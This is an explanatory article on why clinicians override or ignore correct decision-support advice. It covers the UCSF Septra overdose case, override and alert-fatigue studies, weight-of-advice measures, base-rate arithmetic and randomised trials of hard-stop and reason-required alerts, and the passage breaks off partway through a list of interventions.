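# Why correct advice from decision support systems goes unused, and how AI advisors should respond

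## What it means for correct advice to go unused

A decision support system gives a person a warning, prediction or recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Examples include hospital software that warns about a drug dose, a system that sends flood forecasts to a ministry, and a chatbot that suggests a diagnosis to a nurse. People often reject such advice or never read it, and some of this unused advice is correct. Researchers in medicine, psychology and computer science study the problem but do not agree on how to count it.

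*Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (The Hospitalist, 2016) describes a well-known case from 2013, when a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease came to the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) for a routine colonoscopy. He was due one tablet of Septra, a common antibiotic, that evening. His doctor typed 160, meaning milligrams. *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT* (Salber) explains that the order screen had kept the unit of the previous entry, milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The software therefore multiplied the dose by the boy's weight. The doctor and then a pharmacist each got an overdose alert and dismissed it. The boy swallowed 38½ tablets and had a seizure, from which he recovered.

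Robert Wachter, a UCSF physician who tells the story in a book, does not blame this on carelessness. He says in *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?* that the hospital's doctors received 30,000 pop-up alerts in a single month, and its pharmacists 160,000. *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US government's patient-safety site, AHRQ PSNet, reports that colleagues had told the doctor to "just ignore the alerts". The staff also made the opposite mistake of trusting the computer when it was wrong. A nurse working on an unfamiliar ward gave the boy the tablets because the electronic record called for them.

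### Two ways to be wrong about advice

Non-adoption means that a person was given advice and the decision did not follow it, whether the person refused the advice, left it unread or could not act on it. An override is one kind of non-adoption, in which someone makes a recorded choice to proceed against an alert or recommendation. If expert reviewers later examine the case and find the override unjustified, they call it inappropriate.

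Not every override is a mistake, because advice can be wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental studies, uses the usual terms for the two errors, under-reliance for rejecting correct advice and over-reliance for following wrong advice. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) reports how often appropriate and inappropriate alerts each met with appropriate and inappropriate responses. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed the records behind 382 medication alerts in a Seoul emergency department and judged whether each alert, and the doctor's response to it, suited the patient.

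| | Decision followed the advice | Decision did not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | Correct reliance (13 alerts) | Under-reliance (15 alerts) |
| Advice wrong | Over-reliance (8 alerts) | Justified rejection (340 alerts) |

The reviewers could not classify the doctor's response in the remaining six cases. They had also drawn their sample from 20 alerts that doctors frequently overrode, so the proportions do not describe hospital alerts in general. Still, the table shows how much the choice of denominator matters. Doctors left 15 of the 28 relevant alerts unheeded. That is more than half of the relevant alerts but only 4% of all the overrides, so someone could use accurate figures from this table either to criticize doctors or to defend them.

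Most of the 340 justified rejections happened because the software applied general rules that did not account for the individual patient. The doctors had private information, meaning relevant facts that the decision maker knows and the advisor does not.

Even the number of overrides depends on how an override is defined. The Seoul alerts appeared as text beside the order and required no click. Some doctors cancelled an order after an alert and then reissued it, and Park and colleagues counted this as an override if it happened within 48 hours. The computer log listed 182 of the 382 alerts as heeded. After reading the records, the reviewers counted 355 overrides, so at least 155 of those 182 alerts had been overridden.

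A two-by-two table also omits what the person thought beforehand. Someone who already held the right view has followed right advice only in a weak sense. For this reason, 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed recorded people's own answer first, then showed the advice, then asked again. Cases where the first answer and the advice differ are the informative ones. Two popular measures are how often people agree with the advice and how often they switch after seeing it, but neither shows whether doing so was appropriate.

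### Where advice fails

Researchers who study public warnings divide the path from message to action into steps. *From perception to action in public health emergencies* (Wei and Ren, 2026) builds on a model in which a person must encounter a warning, attend to it and understand it before forming a view of the threat, the recommended action and whoever recommends it. For decision support, it helps to separate five points of failure.

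The person may not see the advice. *Evidence-based usability design principles for medication alerting systems* reports that clinicians miss high-risk alerts when the display is too unobtrusive. The person may also see the advice but not understand it, and the same paper lists long or extraneous text and a lack of guidance as causes. Or they may understand the advice but not believe it, perhaps because the last fifty alerts from the same system were useless.

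People may believe correct advice and still not use it because it gives them nothing to do differently. *Clinical problem selection for machine learning-based clinical decision support* (Vinnakota, Hodgman and Ehrmann, 2026) describes a hypothetical intensive care unit where software predicts that a patient will need a breathing tube within 48 hours. A clinician examines the patient, who looks well. The unit already takes vital signs every hour, nothing in the patient's condition justifies stronger breathing support yet, and more tests would use resources without changing anyone's mind. Even if the prediction were almost perfectly accurate, the team would continue the same care.

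Finally, a person may believe the advice and be able to act on it, but have reasons of their own not to. A manager who accepts a forecast that her project will fail may still prefer not to be the one who cancels it. *Decision tools in health care* lists peer pressure and patient choice among the reasons health professionals do not follow guidelines. A doctor who gives in to colleagues against the evidence has probably made a mistake, but respecting an informed patient's refusal may well be right.

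Records seldom distinguish these failures. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* counts an alert as adopted only if the clinician took a clinical action, such as placing an order, and not if they merely acknowledged, deferred or dismissed it. The rule is sensible, but it puts an unread alert and a carefully considered refusal in the same category. The UCSF doctor's click would look the same in a log whether she had read the dose and doubted the warning or had never read it. The remedies also differ. A more prominent display might help with an unread alert but would do nothing for the team with the breathing-tube prediction.

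### Following advice part of the way

When advice is a number, people can follow it partially. Psychologists measure how far with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone first estimates 40, receives advice of 60 and settles on 46. They have moved 6 of the 20 points towards the advice, so the weight is 6/20 = 0.3. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it in full. (If the advice happens to equal the first estimate, the formula divides by zero and the trial has no weight.)

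The example is close to typical behaviour. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way from their own estimate to the advice when the advisor's description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. When two estimates are independent and equally good, it is usually best to move halfway, a weight of 0.5. So people tend to give their own opinion too much weight, even when nothing suggests that they know better. Experiments on algorithm aversion, the tendency to rely less on an algorithm than on a human when the algorithm is at least as good, often use the same measure.

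An average weight can mislead, however, because someone who ignores the advice on 70% of trials and adopts it completely on the other 30% also averages 0.3, without ever compromising. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work that found such a mixture, with responses clustered at 0, 0.5 and 1. In the paper's own experiment, 89 people estimated proportions of coloured dots with a machine's help, and simple averaging was the most common pattern.

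The weight also does not show whether the person was right to hold back. If the true value in the example is 60, moving to 46 cuts the error from 20 to 14, but fully adopting the advice would have removed it. If the true value is 44, the estimate of 46 misses by 2, and full adoption would have missed by 16.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Much of the distrust of alerts has a simple mathematical source. Suppose 1% of 1,000 patients have a dangerous problem, and a test flags 90% of those who have it (90% sensitivity) and raises no alert for 90% of those who do not (90% specificity).

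- Ten patients have the problem. The test flags 9 of them and misses 1.
- The other 990 do not have it. The test flags 10% of them anyway, which is 99 patients.

That makes 108 alerts, of which 9 are true. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true, is 9/108, or about 8%. The test is performing as specified, but there are so many more healthy patients that a small error rate among them produces far more false alerts than true ones. If 10% of the patients had the problem, the same test would give 90 true alerts and 90 false ones, so half of its alerts would be true.

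If a doctor takes five minutes to check each of the 108 alerts, she will spend nine hours and find nine real problems. Because only one alert in 12 is true, checking is worthwhile only if catching a real problem is worth more than an hour of her time. Catching a fatal overdose obviously is, but catching a mild interaction between two drugs that the patient has taken together for years probably is not, and a busy doctor who clicks past such alerts is making reasonable use of her time. According to AHRQ PSNet, most alerts from drug-ordering systems are inconsequential, and in most cases clinicians should ignore them.

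The habit of ignoring useless alerts spreads to alerts that matter. Alert fatigue is a decline in people's response to alerts, which observers attribute to people receiving too many alerts or too many useless ones. Wachter concludes that an unnecessary alert is itself harmful because it makes people less likely to pay attention to the next one. Software makers still have a reason to keep such alerts, because they fear being sued if they remove a warning and a patient is then harmed.

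### Judging whether advice was correct

Advice based on a prediction often can't be judged right or wrong by its outcome. Suppose a system puts the risk of a serious complication at 5% for one operation and 20% for another, and recommends the first. The patient has the first operation and suffers the complication. The recommendation may still have been the best available, since even if the 5% estimate was accurate, about one patient in twenty would have the complication. A single case can hardly show whether the estimate was good, so one has to look at many patients with a 5% estimate and see whether about 5% of them had the complication.

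Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore object to defining good reliance as following advice that turns out correct and rejecting advice that turns out incorrect. They compare people instead with an ideal decision maker who has the same information and maximises the expected payoff. A person's reliance level is the probability of siding with the AI when the AI and the person's own judgement disagree. Under-reliance is then a level below the ideal decision maker's, and over-reliance a level above it. The shortfall in a person's results splits into two parts:

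total loss = (R − Rᵐ)/Δ + (Rᵐ − B)/Δ

Here R is the ideal decision maker's expected payoff, Rᵐ is the best payoff anyone could reach at this person's reliance level, and B is the payoff the person achieves. Δ is the difference between R and the payoff from always siding with either the human or the AI, whichever does better overall. Dividing by Δ puts different studies on one scale. The first term is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little, and the second is the loss from relying on it in the wrong cases.

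The 108 alerts show why the split matters. Suppose the patients' charts contain enough information to identify the nine true alerts. A doctor who reads the charts and heeds only those nine has a reliance level of 1 in 12. A doctor who heeds nine alerts at random has the same reliance level but catches, on average, fewer than one real problem. Urging the second doctor to trust the system more would mostly lead her to act on more false alarms. She needs a way to tell true alerts from false ones. A doctor who ignores all 108 does rely on the system too little, but heeding a few alerts without reading the charts would barely improve her results.

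In practice hospitals cannot compute an ideal decision maker's payoff, so they ask experts to review cases. The experts usually know the outcome, which biases their judgement. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors in the Netherlands scored diagnostic decisions in written cases that differed only in a final sentence giving the outcome. They gave an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit* reports a similar effect among 191 doctors in three of four cases. The exception was a case designed to show excellent care, so hindsight may bias reviewers most when the decision was debatable. Reviewers also disagree with one another. In the Seoul study their agreement beyond chance was moderate on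 whether the alert was relevant (a kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement) and only fair on whether the doctor had responded well (0.28). Counts of inappropriate overrides are uncertain because they depend on these reviews.

### Acceptance and benefit

Acceptance is only one step toward a better result, so measuring how often people accept the advice is not enough, even though it would avoid these difficulties. *The role and benefits of accessing primary care patient records* describes an information value chain. A clinician uses a system, takes in information, makes a decision and starts some treatment or test, and only then can the patient's outcome change, but any of these steps can happen without leading to the next.

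*Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (2024) reports a trial in which a specialist team wrote recommendations for every patient but delivered them for only half. Doctors carried out 33.8% of the delivered recommendations within a day. They also carried out 24.3% of the ones they never received, because they would have done those things anyway. Delivering the advice therefore raised the share carried out by about 9.5 percentage points, but it did not significantly reduce the combined rate of worsening kidney injury, dialysis and death.

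The recommendations may have done little good, or doctors may have followed too few of them for any benefit to show. Pharmacy Times (2026) reports that investigators in a more recent trial of AI-triggered kidney consultations, which also found no benefit, lean towards the second explanation. Care teams in that trial fully followed only 41% of certain treatment recommendations in the consultation group, against 68% under usual care. An acceptance rate cannot show which explanation is right. A system can also achieve a very high rate without changing anything, by recommending only what people were already about to do.

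### Four responses to a refusal

When a person turns down advice, the advisor, human or machine, has four basic options: repeat, escalate, reframe or accept. Repeating means giving the same advice again in the same form. Escalating means making the advice harder to override, for instance by blocking a prescription until the doctor has phoned a pharmacist, or taking the matter to someone other than the decision maker. Reframing means giving the same advice in a different form, such as with a reason, an alternative or a comparison, without deception. Accepting means letting the person's decision stand and no longer pressing the point.

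## Drug-safety alerts that doctors override

Hospitals have millions of records of overridden drug warnings, because the software that displays the warnings also logs when doctors dismiss them. In these records, doctors override most alerts. When reviewers check which overrides were mistakes, the share they judge mistaken varies widely with the type of alert and the software.

### From the rule to the override reason

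When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks the order against a database of rules, which hospitals can buy from companies such as First Databank. A drug-interaction rule can be as simple as a pair of drugs, with an alert that fires if one is ordered while the other is already on the patient's list. Allergy rules compare the drug with the patient's recorded allergies, and duplicate rules check for a similar drug on the list. Kidney rules use laboratory results, because weak kidneys clear many drugs slowly.

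The alert usually interrupts the doctor, often as they sign the order. In one commercial system, all the allergy, interaction and duplicate warnings about a drug appeared in a single window in identical type, so a serious warning looked the same as a minor one. The doctor can accept the alert by cancelling or changing the order, or override it. Few hospitals use hard stops, which block the order until the doctor takes a further step. After an override, the software may prompt the doctor for a reason, usually chosen from a menu.

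Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, collected a year of interaction alerts from ten US health organisations. Clinicians had overridden 91% of the 3.1 million alerts. The shortest menu offered 3 reasons and the longest 100. About 40% of the reasons given were promises to monitor the patient or take other precautions. Choosing "will monitor" does not order any monitoring, however. At nine of the ten organisations the doctor had to order the blood test or heart tracing separately, and could forget to. (One organisation supplied two-thirds of all the reasons, so the percentages mostly describe its doctors and its menu.)

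Some of the reasons clinicians gave can't have been sincere. They justified almost 85,000 overrides with reasons unrelated to drug interactions, such as "patient is NOT pregnant". Many organisations used one menu for every type of alert, and a doctor in a hurry may pick the top item. Where hospitals require a typed reason, users often enter a space or random characters. In almost 12,000 other cases, which the log counts as refusals, the clinician agreed with the alert but overrode it anyway, for example because they planned to stop the other drug.

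Even a sincere reason for overriding an alert may be wrong. At one hospital, a small proportion of clinicians gave "inaccurate warning" as their reason. Reviewers checked a sample of these overrides and found that 40 of the 48 for allergy alerts were appropriate, but none of the 15 for interaction alerts were.

### Which overrides were mistakes

*Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and Slight, 2018) examined three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Clinicians overrode 73.3% of the allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. Across all the types of alert in the study, about 60% of overrides were appropriate, but the share varied widely by type. It was 98% for duplicate-drug alerts, 96.5% for allergy alerts and 82.5% for suggestions to switch to a drug on the hospital's preferred list, but only 26.4% for alerts based on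 the patient's age and 2.2% for kidney alerts.

A later study of kidney alerts in a different system found almost the opposite. Between May 2017 and April 2018, the software issued 37,100 alerts advising a different dose and 5,095 advising against the drug. Clinicians overrode every one of them. Two reviewers examined 300 alerts of each kind and concluded that only 12.5% of the dose alerts and 29.6% of the alerts to avoid a drug should have fired. They judged 90.5% of the dose overrides and 76.5% of the overrides of alerts to avoid a drug appropriate. If those rates held for the whole year, clinicians made around 4,700 inappropriate overrides, about one for every nine alerts. Clinicians had good reason to distrust the system, but they overrode its correct alerts along with the rest.

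Kidney alerts are therefore not inherently good or bad. Nanji and colleagues studied an older system that the hospital had built itself. Staff at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had worked for years to make such a system more specific. In May 2015 the hospital replaced it with a commercial product that lacked this tailoring, and alerts in its intensive care units rose about fivefold. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) found that overrides were also much more frequent under the commercial system.

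A later review of overridden alerts in the same hospital's intensive care units shows where many of the false alarms came from:

- Half of the overridden kidney alerts concerned electrolytes such as potassium, for which the old system had no alerts at all. Among the alerts triggered by sudden kidney injury, half were for patients whose kidneys were already recovering.
- Doctors overrode 99 alerts about a recorded allergy to acetaminophen (paracetamol). In only 10 of these did the record list acetaminophen alone. In the rest it listed a combination product, such as acetaminophen with the opioid oxycodone, and the patient may have reacted to the other ingredient.
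- Some alerts warned of two blood thinners at once when the doctor was stopping one and starting the other. The software still treated the first as active.

More careful doctors would not have made these alerts more useful.

Outpatient studies fall between the extremes. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) reports that clinicians overrode 78.2% of kidney alerts and that only 29.4% of the overrides reviewed were appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) covers interaction alerts in primary care practices that had screened out many unimportant warnings. Clinicians there accepted 40% of the alerts, compared with 9% in the ten organisations that Wright and colleagues studied. The reviewers sampled overrides from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often and still judged 68.2% of them appropriate,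 so a high override rate is weak evidence that a doctor is careless.

O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts and found a pooled override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. The share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. That range is too wide for an average to be much use to a hospital, which would have to review each type of alert in its own system.

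### Harm after an inappropriate override

The best evidence on harm comes from the Boston intensive care units, where researchers followed 2,448 overridden alerts from July 2016 to April 2017. Two pharmacists judged each override against criteria written in advance and approved 81.6% of them. The pharmacists agreed with each other (kappa 0.89) far more often than the reviewers in the Seoul emergency department had, though reviewers who share criteria can agree and still be wrong. Other reviewers, who did not know the pharmacists' verdicts, then looked for injuries from the drugs in question.

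When the patient received the drug, these reviewers found 16.5 definite or possible injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of an injury were about six times as high after an inappropriate override as after an appropriate one. One patient arrived with an abnormal heart tracing, and a doctor overrode a warning about combining the sedating antidepressant trazodone with the patient's HIV drug, ritonavir. The patient had a cardiac arrest and died a few days later. The reviewers considered the override a possible cause.

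There are reasons to be cautious about the sixfold figure. The reviewers found 56 injuries and thought 52 could have had another cause. Most of the serious ones were a lengthened QT interval, a change on the heart tracing that patients would not feel but that raises the risk of a dangerous rhythm. The measurements may also have inflated the difference. The pharmacists considered the patient's QT interval before treatment when judging an override, and the other reviewers counted a QT interval above 500 milliseconds as an injury. A patient who started with a long interval was therefore more likely to end up in both categories, regardless of the drug's effect.

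The kidney study had a similar result, with much smaller numbers. Reviewers found five injuries among the 600 alerts they examined, four of them after inappropriate overrides. The rates were roughly 4 injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 1 per 500 appropriate ones. Wong and colleagues, however, found no injuries after 43 overrides of alerts about drug combinations that the software classed as contraindicated (not to be used together). With only 43 cases, a true injury rate of up to about 7% could still have produced no injuries.

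Together, these studies suggest that expert reviewers can pick out the riskier overrides, and that most overrides, including most inappropriate ones, do no visible harm during the hospital stay. Because the patient nearly always seems fine, a doctor gets little feedback from a mistaken override. The research is also thin, since only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed looked at clinical outcomes.

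### An explanation without a measure

Doctors, researchers and software companies commonly attribute overrides to alert fatigue. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) searched 22 systematic reviews for the definitions researchers use to decide whether fatigue is present. Only one review contained such a definition, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. That definition can't be used to test whether more alerts cause fatigue, because it already counts more alerts as more fatigue. The reviews commonly reported override rates, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate. O'Sullivan and colleagues likewise found no consistent measure.

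Blaming overrides on fatigue can be circular if the only evidence that doctors are fatigued is that they override alerts. A doctor who rejects 95% of alerts because 95% are wrong would then count as severely fatigued.

Ray and colleagues propose to measure fatigue as a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after controlling for other influences. This would separate fatigue from justified rejection. It would be expensive, because experts would have to keep judging cases. It also needs a baseline from before the fatigue set in. A doctor who joins a hospital with a notoriously bad system may learn from colleagues to ignore it in the first week, as the staff at UCSF did. Her responses would be poor from the start, so they would show no decline.

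A simpler test is to compare types of alert. Ray and colleagues reason that if fatigue were the main cause, doctors would override all types at similar rates, since a tired or overwhelmed person dismisses whatever appears. In the Boston intensive care units, clinicians overrode between 84% and 97% of allergy, interaction, dose and kidney alerts, but only 2.3% of alerts about drugs that are risky for older patients. All these alerts appeared in the same units, amid the same large number of pop-ups, so the clinicians had not stopped reading them. The researchers suspected that the alerts for older patients were overridden less often because they were the most specific to the patient. Substitutes for those drugs may also have been easier to find.

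Overrides of allergy alerts look more like a result of fatigue. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026), clinicians overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023, an average of 11 alerts per patient. They overrode 98.5% of the alerts about life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others, so severity made almost no difference. If doctors were reading and weighing each alert, the two rates would probably differ more. This isn't conclusive, because a record of a severe reaction can be just as outdated or mistaken as a record of itching.

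### Overload, desensitisation and distrust

Researchers use "alert fatigue" for at least two different mechanisms. One is overload, in which a doctor has too much information and too little time to pick out what is relevant, so the hospital should cut useless alerts or simplify the work. Another is desensitisation, in which a doctor responds less and less to an alert simply because it has become familiar. In that case, the hospital should retire old alerts or change how they look.

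In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) compared the two using records from 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City. The records covered three and a half years and included about 1.27 million reminders (for example, that a patient was due a vaccine or a diabetes test) and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, which left that rate almost no room to fall, so the informative results concern reminders.

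Acceptance of reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per patient visit. This is a relative drop, such as from 20% to 14%, and it compounds, so a clinician who received three more reminders per visit than a colleague would be expected to accept them about a third as often. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that the clinician had already received for the same patient that year. The number of visits a clinician handled in a year made no difference.

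To test whether clinicians become desensitised to reminders over time, Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders from their first month. Acceptance fell after an early peak for only one, a flu vaccine reminder. By late in the season, many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere.

These results fit overload better than desensitisation, but not perfectly. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, although we would expect them to accept fewer if all alerts competed for the same attention. Ancker and colleagues suggest that some unmeasured difference between patients might explain this. Six reminders are also a small sample, and the clinicians who received them were already getting more than 4,000 reminders a year. If people become desensitised to pop-ups in general, it may have happened long before the study began.

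Other evidence is mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, which looks like desensitisation. They also cite a randomised trial of public health messages, in which each extra message per week cut the odds of recalling a message's content by 41%. That supports overload, although recalling a message is different from acting on it. *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts* (Topaz, Seger and colleagues, 2015) reports that the override rate for opioid allergy alerts at two Boston hospitals rose over a decade, reaching 89.7% in 2013. Doctors may have grown used to the alerts, or learned that many were not about true allergies. In 38.2% of cases, the recorded reaction was a non-immune one, such as an upset stomach.

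Learned distrust is a third possibility, and it explains much of the evidence without assuming that doctors are tired or numb. People who have learned that many alarms are false sometimes respond to roughly the same proportion of alarms as are true. *Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care* (Litchfield, 2025) reviewed nine studies of general practitioners' views. The doctors valued reminders as a safety net, especially on busy days. They complained about the number of reminders, but also about inaccurate content and advice that ignored the patient's circumstances. Distrust would explain why the Boston clinicians treated alerts for older patients so differently from the rest. It fits the kidney study less well, because clinicians who matched their responses to the share of true alerts would have accepted about one dose alert in eight, and these clinicians accepted none.

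If doctors override alerts mainly out of distrust, making the alerts more accurate should raise acceptance, though perhaps slowly. If the main problem is overload, even accurate advice will go unused when there is too much of it or it takes too much effort to use.

A recent study of a more accurate tool gives some support to the second view. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a four-week evaluation, published in *Nature Medicine*, of SHAKED, an emergency department assistant built from several large language models. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate. Even so, the share of use by doctors fell from 68% to 30%, and each additional hour on shift cut the odds that a doctor would open the tool by 28%. At that rate, a doctor with a 50% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 21% chance four hours later.

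Yesil, a doctor who founded a health AI company, blames fatigue. But the later hours of a shift may also bring more crowding, or more patients whose treatment is already decided, and the figures he reports do not separate these causes. The doctors were also more likely to use the tool for radiology consultations, so they seem to have saved it for cases where they expected it to help. Unlike a drug alert, SHAKED appeared only when doctors chose to open it, and they never saw most of the advice they didn't use. The result does not contradict the finding that workload made no difference in the New York clinics, because Ancker and colleagues counted visits per year, which is a poor measure of how a doctor feels in the ninth hour of a shift.

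Time pressure does not always make doctors dismiss more alerts, either. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (2020) reports that doctors in another emergency department overrode 63.8% of 102,887 alerts. They overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill. Presumably, doctors are under the greatest pressure when treating the most severely ill, and a drug error would matter most for those patients.

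### Repeating the same alert

About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts in the New York clinics were repeats. Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians who had overridden a reminder the first time overrode later repeats 87.9% of the time, compared with 51.9% for those who had accepted it. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58.4%.

After a refusal, about one in eight repeated reminders succeeded, compared with only one in a thousand repeated drug alerts. The difference makes sense because circumstances can change between reminders. A patient who had no time for a vaccine in March may have time in May. But a doctor who overrode an interaction alert because the patient has taken both drugs safely for years still has that reason at the next prescription, and the alert contains no new information to counter it.

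The study was observational, so it cannot establish that repetition makes clinicians ignore reminders. Low acceptance may instead cause the repetition. Once a clinician orders an overdue cholesterol test, the reminder should not reappear until the next test is due. If the clinician ignores it, it is likely to appear again at the next visit. Clinicians who accept few reminders would therefore get more repeats, and more reminders per visit, even if repetition had no effect on them. The one-in-eight figure has a similar weakness, since some of those clinicians would have ordered the test or vaccine at the later visit without a second reminder.

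Ancker and colleagues also did not judge which overrides were appropriate. If most of the repeated alerts were wrong for the patient, a 99.9% rejection rate is not a failure by the doctors. A hospital could learn more by switching off repeats for a random half of its clinicians and having reviewers compare how well both groups respond to the remaining alerts. Until someone does that, the main reason not to repeat a refused drug alert unchanged is that the repeat is very unlikely to succeed and still takes a moment of the doctor's attention.

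## Trials of stronger and differently worded alerts

When doctors keep dismissing an alert, a hospital can change its content or make it harder to dismiss. Four large randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the new alert, have tested these approaches, with very different results. The alert that changed prescribing most also delayed treatment for four patients, and an alert that was almost always accurate had no overall benefit for patients.

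### Blocking the order

*Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (Strom, Schinnar and Aberra, 2010) tested an alert on an unusually good target, the prescribing of warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (Septra, the antibiotic in the UCSF overdose). Warfarin thins the blood, and patients who take both drugs are much more likely to bleed. According to Penn Medicine, the health system that ran the trial, Brian Strom considers this one of the very few drug interactions with proven importance.

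The trial included 1,981 clinicians, mostly resident doctors, at two Philadelphia hospitals. For half of them, an order that would combine the two drugs brought up a message that the system could not process it. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, clinicians could get around the block by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, an infection that mainly threatens people with weak immune systems, or by phoning the pharmacist. These options made the alert a "nearly" hard stop. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the clinician to recommend stopping the combination, which was the hospitals' usual practice.

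The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 hard stops (57.2%) and 20 of 148 control-group alerts (13.5%). That is a very large effect, given how often doctors override ordinary interaction alerts.

The trial ended early, after about six months, because four patients in the hard-stop group had gone without a drug they needed, two of them waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days. None of the four came to harm, but David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital argued in an editorial that the antibiotic was the best drug for some serious infections, and that waiting for it was riskier than taking it with warfarin. Strom attributes the delays to clinicians who got distracted partway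 through the order and never phoned the pharmacist.

If he is right, the 57.2% overstates the alert's success. A doctor who meant to phone and forgot did not reorder within ten minutes, so the trial counted the lapse as a desired response, the same as a deliberate switch to another antibiotic. The researchers had foreseen this danger. The registry entry, MedPath's *Randomized controlled study trimethoprim sulfamethoxazole warfarin*, lists delayed antibiotic treatment and accidental stopping of warfarin as outcomes to watch, but not bleeding, which the alert was meant to prevent.

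This makes the block's benefits and harms hard to compare. At the control group's rate, clinicians would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders instead of 111. The block therefore prevented about 85 additional orders for at least ten minutes and caused four known delays, or one for every 21 additional orders prevented. Whether the block was worthwhile depends on how many of those 85 patients would have bled.

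The hospitals' ethics board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the hard stop was so obviously better that leaving the control group without it would be unethical. It approved the trial only on condition that someone monitored patients for harm. After the trial, the two hospitals went back to relying on pharmacists' calls. About 300 patients a year still received both drugs, which can be the right choice for some people with HIV.

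A hard stop works badly when the doctor has information the system lacks. The designers had allowed for only one good reason to combine the drugs, and a doctor with a different good reason had to find time for a phone call. Strom would reserve hard stops for orders that are never justified, such as prescribing a pregnant woman the acne drug isotretinoin, which causes birth defects.

### Requiring a reason

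A milder step is to let the order through once the doctor has given a reason for it. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, using alerts for warfarin combined with anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, another combination that can cause bleeding. The trial began within a week of the hard-stop trial and ran for 16 months. Half of its 1,963 clinicians saw the software company's standard passive alert, and the other half saw a customised alert that required a response. According to the registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Warfarin and Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs (NSAID) Customized Alert*, clinicians in the second group had to pause and enter a specific reason for the override.

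The customised alert did no better than the passive one. Clinicians refrained from reordering the drug after 114 of 464 customised alerts (25%) and 154 of 560 passive ones (28%). After adjustment, the odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times as high with the customised alert (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16). A modest benefit is still possible, but not one close to the size of the hard stop's.

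*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, notes that only interruptive alerts have support from randomised trials, and that usability principles also favour them. But for hospitals choosing between alert designs, Strom and colleagues' result suggests that interruption alone is not enough. The result also fits the insincere reasons in the override logs. Giving a reason that nobody reads takes the doctor a few seconds, whereas the hard stop required a phone call and a conversation with someone who might disagree.

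### Justifications and peer comparison

Asking for reasons did work in a trial of antibiotic prescribing, which the journal *JAMA* published in 2016. It involved 248 clinicians at 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles. The researchers looked at visits for acute bronchitis, flu and unspecified infections of the nose and throat, which antibiotics do not help. All the clinicians received education about the prescribing guidelines. Each practice then got none, one, two or all three of these interventions for 18 months:

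- Suggested alternatives: the record system offered a set of non-antibiotic treatments to order instead.
- Written justification: a clinician who prescribed an antibiotic had to face a prompt for a typed reason, which went into the patient's record.
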